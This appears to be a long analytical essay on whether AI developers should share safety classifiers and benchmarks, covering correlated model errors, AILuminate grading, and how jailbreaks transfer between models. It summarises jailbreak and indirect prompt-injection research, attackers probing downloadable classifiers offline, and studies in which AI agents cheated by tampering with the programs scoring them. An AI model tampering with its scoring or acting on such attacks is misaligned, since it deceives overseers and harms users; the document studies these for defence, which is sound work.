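Companies monitor chatbots for misuse, so someone who tries one jailbreak after another may lose their account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this kind of monitoring among the standard safeguards. But companies can't see what an attacker does with a downloaded classifier, so the attacker can test any number of inputs on it and try a live service only after finding one that works.

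Reusing a model or safeguard makes each flaw more useful to an attacker, because the same attack may work on many systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt could affect every AI agent built on the same model at once. Earlier experiments cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* found that the more structure two models share, the more readily an attack on one works on the other.

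A prompt that gets past the classifier often still has to get past the other guardrails. The argument that shared safeguards spread the same blind spots therefore applies fully only where the classifier decides the outcome, and partly where the model and the classifier learned from the same prompts.

Openness also helps defenders, who can search for the same flaws and may find them first. But each service that runs its own copy of the classifier then has to install a fixed version, whereas the owner of a hosted classifier can fix it once for every customer.

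### Premise 4: good choices for each developer can be bad for the group

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that sensible individual choices can leave a whole group worse off. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own reviewer's ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

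In an invented example of the problem, one of three applicants is outstanding and worth 1 to the firm that hires them, and the other two are worth 0. Each firm's reviewer ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time and last otherwise, independently of the other firm's reviewer. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The table gives a firm's expected gain.

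| | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.56 | 0.40 |

If both firms use their own reviewers, at least one reviewer spots the outstanding applicant with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so each firm gains 0.42 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its gain rises to 0.56 and the other firm's falls to 0.36. The other firm can then get 0.40 by switching too, so the algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, one of them hires the outstanding applicant only 80% of the time, and each gains 0.40 instead of the original 0.42. They do worse because the second copy of the algorithm repeats the first one's mistakes, which a second reviewer might have caught.

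The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off. The conditions don't always hold, and in one standard model of ranking errors, called Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference. The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples the firms lose about 4%, and in another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

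Only some of these assumptions fit safety filters. The assumption that a shared classifier is better than what most firms could build is realistic, but it is less realistic to assume that the firms' own classifiers would fail independently, because many developers use the same prompts and labels. The assumption of competition doesn't fit at all, since classifiers don't compete for requests. If 100 services replace filters that catch 60% of harmful requests with a shared one that catches 80%, every service blocks more of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sharing a better classifier makes services less safe on average.

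The arithmetic applies better when several companies screen the same request, as when a cloud host and an app developer each put a filter in front of the same chatbot. Two independent filters that each catch 60% of harmful requests together catch 84%, while two copies of the 80% filter still catch only 80%. If each company picks the filter with the best score without asking what the other uses, they may end up with less protection than two weaker, independent filters would give.

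*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later proved that firms choosing selfishly in the hiring model still get at least half of the best possible total, and concluded that monoculture is "not that bad". (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) But the proof assumes that, for any two applicants, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. The paper also shows that without this assumption, the loss can be arbitrarily large. A classifier is regularly wrong within its blind spots, and attackers look for those places, so this guarantee does little to answer critics of shared safeguards.

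The better support for this premise is that other people bear much of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may invest too little in safety when the victims are third parties. Toups and colleagues write that a company usually can't see its competitors' decisions, and that no single company is responsible for the cases in which all of them fail. A developer choosing a classifier has much more reason to ask how well it works than how many other services already use it.

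## The case for common safety tools and tests

Defenders of common safety tools say that most developers would otherwise use something weaker, or nothing. Monoculture looks worst when compared with a range of good safeguards built by different teams, but defenders say most developers don't have that alternative. They also argue that common tests make systems comparable, that buyers and regulators can verify a claim only against an agreed measure, that many people can inspect and repair an open tool, and that safety expertise is too scarce for every developer to build its own safeguards.

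### Comparing systems on the same test

Results from separate tests of the same behavior are hard to compare. The US standards agency NIST found cheating by AI models in 0.3% of its logs from one hacking benchmark, and another team found it in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The newer models may cheat more, or the auditors may have defined cheating differently or looked harder. But readers can compare the 22 models in Kouremetis's study, because all attempted the same 23 tasks under the same instructions.

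The security company Gray Swan does this for a wider range of hazards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 model releases. The company writes the tests, runs new models on them and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. One benchmark gives AI agents ordinary work in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Two others measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

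| Model (November 2026) | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The full range for cheating is much wider. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the worst rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is nearly 80 times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. It is also eight times the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer would learn little from the company's name. Smaller gaps may be due to chance. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

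The ranking of models also depends on the hazard. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents read strangers' emails might reasonably choose a model that resists these attacks, even if it did worse on cheating.

### Finding failures that systems share

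Even critics of monoculture need common tests, because the only way to tell whether two systems share a blind spot is to give both the same inputs. A developer who tests only its own model may mistake a weakness common to many models for one specific to its own. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and that all five cheated. In Kouremetis's baseline test, 21 of 22 models cheated, and eight still did after the strictest warning he tried.

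These results show that a weakness is common, but not whether the models fail on the same tasks. To find that out, researchers need each system's answer to each input, which Toups and colleagues had when they measured joint failures in commercial AI systems.

### How AILuminate turns responses into a grade

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the most developed shared test for chatbots. Meta adopted MLCommons' harm categories for Llama Guard. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test's first version works.

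The test is based on a written standard that defines 12 hazards. Five are physical, such as violent crime and suicide, and five are non-physical, such as defamation and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, are hazards only in some settings. For each hazard, the standard specifies which responses are acceptable. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not encourage or enable one.

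Three contractors wrote prompts meant to draw out unacceptable responses. Half the prompts imitate people who ask outright, and the rest imitate people who know a little about safeguards and might, for example, claim to be safety researchers. MLCommons divided the prompts at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems. A tenth of it is public, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons keeps the official set secret to make it harder for developers to fit their systems to the test.

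In the official test, MLCommons sends the system each prompt separately, with no follow-up questions. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the system can be a model alone or a model with its guardrails. In its first round, MLCommons tested two Mistral models with and without a filter on their output. A buyer can compare the results to see what the filter adds.

A group of AI models then grades every response as violating the standard or not. MLCommons uses several graders so that the bias of one, such as favoring its own developer's chatbots, doesn't decide the result. Some are general-purpose models with special instructions, and others are open safety classifiers that MLCommons fine-tuned on responses that were each labeled by three people. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their grades. A developer with the graders could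 use them as a filter in its product and get a perfect score without making the product perfectly safe.

The test's graders may have the same weaknesses as the filters in the products being tested. MLCommons's candidates for graders included Llama Guard, WildGuard, Aegis Guard and ShieldGemma, which all have links to Anthropic's prompts. If a product uses one of these as a filter and a closely related one is among the graders, both may miss the same harmful response, and the product would get a better grade than it deserved. Using several graders reduces this risk, but less so if they were trained on similar data.

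The grade depends mainly on how a system compares with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. "Good" means about as safe as a small model that anyone can download. The table shows what each grade would require if the reference system gave violating responses to 2% of prompts, a figure invented for illustration.

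| Grade | Rule | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

MLCommons chose graders that rarely miss a violation, so they often flag acceptable responses. This bias doesn't cancel out when a system is compared with the reference system, though Ghosh and colleagues argue that it matters less than it seems because the reference system's score has the same bias. Suppose the graders catch every violation and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses. A system with a true violation rate of 0.5% would score about 1.5%, and a reference system with a true rate of 2% would score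 about 3%. The first system breaks the standard a quarter as often as the reference but would appear to break it half as often. A system that never broke the standard would have about 120 flagged responses, ten times the limit for "Excellent".

AILuminate has grown quickly. The first published results, in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, covered 15 systems from 2024. Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B got "Very Good", the same grade as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026 the AILuminate family of tests had 59,624 prompts and 477 images, and MLCommons had tested 109 models, according to its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The safety test is now available in English, French and Chinese.

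A good grade is little evidence that a system can resist skilled attackers, because the test prompts imitate people with at most a basic knowledge of safeguards. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since drafted a separate jailbreak test, which measures how far a system's safety drops under attack. MLCommons does not name the models in its draft results.

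### Claims that buyers and regulators can verify

When a company calls its new model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on tests someone chose. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's own claims, and adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If each company chooses its own tests, a buyer can't tell whether one product is safer than another or was tested on easier questions.

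Outside assessors don't fully solve this if companies set the terms of their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before the assessors publish. Allowing time for repairs is sensible, but a regulator comparing OpenAI with Google would need both companies to accept the same terms.

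An agreed test makes some misleading claims easier to catch, because the organization that runs it can set rules for how companies use it and report their results. MLCommons requires that the product a company advertises match the version tested, including its safety features and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Companies must label results from retired versions of the test as obsolete, and they may not train a system to refuse the test's topics selectively. Those that break the rules risk public correction or a permanent ban.

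In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson says AI models need industry-standard testing, as cars and planes do. The comparison works for accidents but is weaker for deliberate misuse, because attackers, unlike road hazards, can study a test and look for what it leaves out.

Independence is another difficulty. AILuminate's working group includes people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the benchmark grades. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal. These ties are a reason to want more than one test, although they don't show that any score is wrong, and developers have expertise that a good test needs. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also advises against relying on AILuminate alone.

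### Tools that many people can inspect and repair

Open projects share different parts of a safeguard, and how a flaw spreads depends on which part is shared. With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI shares the weights of a trained classifier, so a blind spot in the classifier can affect every service that uses it, even if each service writes its own policy.

Services can also share the policy, because it is ordinary text. A lawyer or child-protection worker who couldn't retrain a classifier could still spot a missing rule and propose better wording. The risk is that many services copy the same incomplete policy. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit founded in 2025, worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. It develops free moderation software and runs a community where users of open safety models exchange results and advice.

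Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, the library for switching between classifiers, standardizes only their interface, converting each classifier's input and output formats into a common one. *Introducing any-guardrail* describes plans to support commercial classifiers and add an easy way to fine-tune open ones. A common interface makes it easier to use a variety of classifiers, although an error in the conversion code could make several unrelated ones fail together.

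Defenders of open tools often use the argument for open-source software, that many readers will find the mistakes, but it applies only partly to classifiers. People can learn almost nothing about which requests a classifier will miss by reading its weights, so they have to run tests to find its mistakes and usually have to train it further to fix them. Outsiders can do both with an open classifier. Wu and colleagues could compare 18 classifiers side by side because they could run them all, and NVIDIA could fine-tune Llama Guard into a new classifier because Meta had released it. With a closed classifier, outsiders can report a failure but have to rely on the owner to fix it.

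### Developers who can't build their own

To build AILuminate, MLCommons considered more than 25 suppliers to find three that could write prompts, hired two more companies to label responses, and had three people label each one. A classifier needs similar work and then regular updates. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are among the richest companies in the industry, notes that safeguards differ widely in the time and resources they take. A five-person company selling a homework assistant can't do all this work, and without a shared classifier, its only protection might be the refusal training of the model it licensed.

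Small developers still have to adapt what they download. Mozilla.ai reports that one of the biggest complaints about safety classifiers is that they work poorly in a particular company's setting, because its users write differently from the training data or its policy forbids different things. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls one-size-fits-all safeguards unfeasible and describes IBM's alternative, a set of small detectors that IBM maintains centrally, with policies that each customer chooses. IBM updates the detectors with data from real use. A small developer working alone would have too few users to collect such data.

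Scarce expertise is the strongest reason to share a classifier when an organization would otherwise have none. It is a weaker reason for a bank or a large software company that could afford its own but downloads a free one to save money.

### A good shared classifier against weaker separate ones

Suppose a shared classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, while 100 services could each build their own classifier that misses 15%. Assume also that the separate classifiers fail independently, which favors using separate classifiers, and that any request that gets past a classifier does harm. The first four rows of the table cover one harmful request sent to every service. The last two cover an attacker who keeps trying new requests and reuses any that work.

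| | Shared classifier, misses 5% | Separate classifiers, each misses 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 5 | 15 |
| Chance that at least one service fails | 5% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that more than 30 fail | 5% | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number of failures | 500 | About 238 |
| Average attempts to get past one chosen service | 20 | About 7 |
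| Average attempts to get past all 100 | About 119 | About 667 |

The services in this example and their customers are all better off with the shared classifier, because it lets through a third as many harmful requests. A developer whose own classifier missed only 3% of them would be worse off if it switched.

For everyone else, the answer depends on how the harm adds up. If each failure does separate damage, as when a chatbot helps one scammer write to one victim, the shared classifier cuts the total harm by two-thirds. Its advantage is even larger when one failure is as bad as a hundred. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs them only once, and their first request would probably succeed at about 15 services with separate classifiers, whereas getting past the shared one would take 20 requests on average.

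Separate classifiers become the better choice when failures do more harm by happening together. Suppose companies run AI agents that handle payments, and one malicious instruction takes over the agents at all of them on the same morning. Banks and security teams that could deal with 15 such cases might be unable to deal with 100. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, expected harm is about twice as high with the shared classifier, even though it is three times as accurate. The separate classifiers could each miss up to 22% of requests before they became the worse choice. At the original miss rates, separate classifiers are better whenever harm grows with a power of the number of failures above about 1.6.

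Separate classifiers are also the better defense against an attacker who wants to get into every service. A request that beats the shared classifier takes longer to find, but it then works on the other 99 services. With separate classifiers, the attacker has to start again at each service, which takes more than five times as much effort in total. If the shared classifier is open, the attacker can also make the first 20 attempts in private.

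All of this assumes that separately built classifiers fail independently, and their advantage depends heavily on that assumption. Even when harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the shared classifier becomes the better choice again once the correlation between the separate classifiers' failures exceeds about 0.21. For the two AI judges that Yang tested, the correlation works out at about 0.44, though this is only a rough guide to classifiers because the judges were looking for dangerous actions by AI agents. At a correlation of 0.44, expected harm would be about 790 units with separate classifiers, compared with 500 with the shared one.

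## The case that using different tools changes little

Separate classifiers beat a good shared one only if they fail on different requests, and skeptics doubt that they would. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, use similar methods and compete on the same benchmarks, so their models may have much the same weaknesses. A company that replaces one shared classifier with three from different vendors could pay for three and get little more protection than one gives.

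Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models that answered questions, traded or wrote code. It is strong evidence about how similar those models are, but much weaker evidence about safety filters.

### Different companies, the same wrong answers

Accurate models often agree simply because they are often right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, mostly by models from 2024 or earlier.

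| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong answers. Many questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, and even unrelated models would tend to choose it. That probably explains part of the gap, but some pairs of models agree too often for it to explain all of it. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

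Accuracy and shared origin both increased agreement between models, but their relative importance differed between the leaderboards. On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. On Hugging Face, which ranks open models, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared architecture. Open safety classifiers are more like the Hugging Face models than the Helm ones, so shared origins may matter more for them than they did on Helm.

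Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA. In its simplest form:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and 1 means they always agree. For two safeguards with equal failure rates, this score equals the correlation ρ. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer.

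Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from 2024 or earlier into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. The study doesn't show what caused the trend. It used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard as Kim and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

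Newer models also fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%, so measuring models two at a time can understate how often a whole group fails together. In a smaller group of 15 models, errors were only slightly less correlated between companies (0.46) than within a company (0.53) on a mix of tests.

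### How many independent models a panel is worth

If the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of all n is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. That number cannot exceed 1/ρ however many models the panel includes, so the limit is two at a correlation of 0.5.

Three 2026 papers report this figure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested panels of AI judges, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had small models make rough numerical estimates.

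| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Independent models it is worth | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine AI judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Ten open-weight AI judges | about 0.21 | 3.5 | about 4.9 |
| 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The nine judges in the first panel were all wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In the example of 100 services, a correlation of about 0.21 between separate classifiers was enough to eliminate their advantage over a better shared one. The correlation among the ten judges is about that high, and in the other two panels it is well above that.

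### Whether the company or the capability matters

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that, in simulated markets, capability predicted how alike two models were, but a shared company did not. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how closely the remainder matched in each of the 21 pairs of models. Even combining an unlimited number of such models would leave about half the variance of a single one.

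The finding about companies rests on very few cases. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, and a real effect could easily go unnoticed in so few. The study's most dramatic result comes from markets that each used only one AI model, so it doesn't test a mix of companies. When every AI trader in those markets read the same false commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in a market of random traders.

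*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a larger test that is closer to what a safety classifier does. Pairs of open models judged whether claims were true, and simple detectors read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of detector, that share rose slightly.

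The formula for joint failure shows why the benefit was so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they both accept the same 9.8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% when the correlation is 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate from 20% to 17% lowers the joint rate slightly more, to 8.0%. A buyer who switches to a less accurate brand for variety could easily end up worse off.

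Other studies complicate the claim that better models are more alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between 2024 versions of Claude and Gemini when they forecast real events. Spiro's measure exaggerates the similarity because it subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts. By that measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, the contrast suggests that the similarity between two brands can depend heavily on the task.

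### Answers that only look different

A company might try to find independent models by choosing ones that give different answers to ordinary questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether this works. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared each pair of models in two ways.

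One comparison measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The other used a file-compression program, which can shrink two texts further together than separately if they share patterns. Tieman and Markou also compressed versions of the answers with their bytes shuffled, and removed the similarity those versions predicted. This removed the effects of length and choice of characters, leaving similarities in how the models ordered and structured their answers.

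They then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that differed more on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for meaning and capability. Pairs that differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers once the compression measure was held fixed. The −0.22 correlation is modest, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used better tools to compare meaning. Two models can therefore give answers that seem different and still make the same mistakes.

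### Programs written by coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening test, and they ran those programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

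Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting helped much less with mistakes that many programs shared. The most common of these was using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

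About 68% of the groups of three never failed, but the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs each. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs. Using different coding agents only partly solved the problem. When both programs in a pair had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

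In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. No combination of models beat the best single model. The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that many of those that failed on different tests had the same underlying fault.

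Unlike Goel and colleagues, they found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. Many weaker models made the same simple errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided them.

### From questions and code to safety filters

None of these studies measured how often safety classifiers miss the same harmful requests, and some of the results don't apply to such classifiers. Kim and colleagues' measure has no equivalent for classifiers that label requests safe or unsafe, because two that miss a harmful request have both called it safe and so always give the same wrong answer. The important measure is how often both miss, which CAPA and the correlation figures can capture.

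Unlike the answer to a math problem, a safety label depends on a policy, so classifiers trained under different policies should differ more on borderline requests than on flagrant ones. Classifiers are also usually much smaller than the chatbots they protect. If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, small classifiers' mistakes may be less alike than those of the leading chatbots, but Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest the opposite.

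The closest evidence comes from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), which compared the verdicts of three open safety classifiers. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed well beyond chance, scoring 0.60 where 1 is perfect agreement, while Llama Guard agreed less with either of them. These comparisons include agreement on correct verdicts, so they do not measure shared blind spots, but they do suggest that the choice of classifiers matters.

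Results from fixed sets of questions also provide little evidence about attackers. Similarity between models may help predict which jailbreaks transfer from one to another, but this needs to be tested with actual attacks.

### Partial independence is still worth having

People who favor using different tools can accept most of this evidence and still add a second brand of classifier. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful requests, and their errors are as correlated as those Gorbett and colleagues found.

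| Second classifier | Harmful requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| Identical copy of the first | 5% |
| Different model from the same family (correlation 0.36) | 2.0% |
| Model from another family (correlation 0.26) | 1.5% |
| Fully independent model | 0.25% |

The model from another family still catches 70% of what the first classifier misses, even though the two classifiers' errors are far from independent. Changing families also matters more here than in the example with 20% error rates, because most joint failures come from correlation when each classifier is accurate.

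The experiments support a limited benefit of this kind. When Nogueira and colleagues took votes among three programs, programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain possible if the programs failed independently, compared with 27% for programs from the same model. All twelve models did better in mixed groups. Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models that differed on their compression measure. Under majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

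Adding a different kind of check may help more than switching suppliers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that models from different suppliers can be trained on much the same data, whereas fixed-rule software analyzers and formal proofs don't share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover. These checks are easier to apply to code than to chatbots, since no proof can establish that a user's question is harmless.

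Buyers can also test particular combinations instead of relying on company names. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Differences in accuracy explain some of that range, but pairs from the same family and pairs from different families differed by only about one percentage point on average.

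## Why an attack on one model often works on another

Someone who finds a jailbreak for one chatbot can try it on all the others. If it works on them because their developers used the same safety data and classifiers, using different ones for each model should help. But the language models may also have learned to represent language in similar ways, in which case the jailbreak could work even on models whose developers shared no safety data or classifiers.

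### Altered pictures and early chatbot jailbreaks

Attacks transferred between models before refusal training existed. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make an image classifier mislabel it. The altered pictures often fooled other classifiers too. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) notes that this can happen even between models with different designs and training data. The 2014 classifiers had no refusal training or guardrails, so shared safety tools can't be the only cause of transfer.

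In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that jailbreaks they made for two families of small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, also worked on commercial chatbots. The jailbreaks succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026).

In later tests, this kind of transfer was much less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the same type of attack on 13 open models. They reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 but had little on GPT-4, and the jailbreaks had no effect on three of the open models. Jailbreaks made for one size of Meta's Llama 2 did not work reliably even on another size.

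Models trained with preference optimization, which favors the answers that people or other models rank higher, were very hard to break. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers often refused plain harmful requests, but attacks broke them easily. So safety training does affect transfer, at least by making some targets harder to break.

A failed transfer is weak evidence about whether two models have the same weak points if the attack barely works on its original target. For example, jailbreaks made specifically for the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

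### What predicts transfer between two models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a much larger test on 20 open models from 2024. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs. They collected ten responses from each model to each input, about two million in all, and a grader scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

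The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength against the first model in a pair as its average score over the ten responses. They counted it as successful against the second model if the highest-scoring of the ten responses reached at least 0.5. They then measured how well strength against the first model predicted success against the second. The measure is the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded against the second model was stronger against the first than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. The measure can be high even if one model is jailbroken much less often than the other, as long as the same jailbreaks tend to work best on both.

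The 20 models form 380 pairs if each direction of transfer counts separately. For every pair, the researchers also measured how similarly the two models represent language, using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and prompts that it treats as related get similar numbers. The researchers found the 100 nearest neighbors of each prompt in both models. They then divided the number of neighbor links found in both models by the number found in at least one:

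similarity = links in both models / links in either model

If two models agree on 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbors, their two lists contain 140 different neighbors in total, and the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Two models that arranged the prompts at random would agree on about one neighbor in 100 and score about 0.005. Because the prompts are harmless, the score should depend little on how the models refuse.

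Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between the most similar pairs of models, but they also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs, so two models can be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks without representing language very similarly. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

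These correlations can't distinguish between the two explanations, because models from one developer often share both their general training and their safety training. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public hacking competition, found that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, as either explanation would predict.

The strength of an attack can explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other. Similarity can't, since the similarity score between two models is the same both ways. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in another competition. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3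 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models but never on Claude Opus 4.5.

Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made transfer look more common than it is. Still, the pattern suggests that when the best-defended model fails, other developers should check their own models for the same failure.

### Imitating a model's harmless answers

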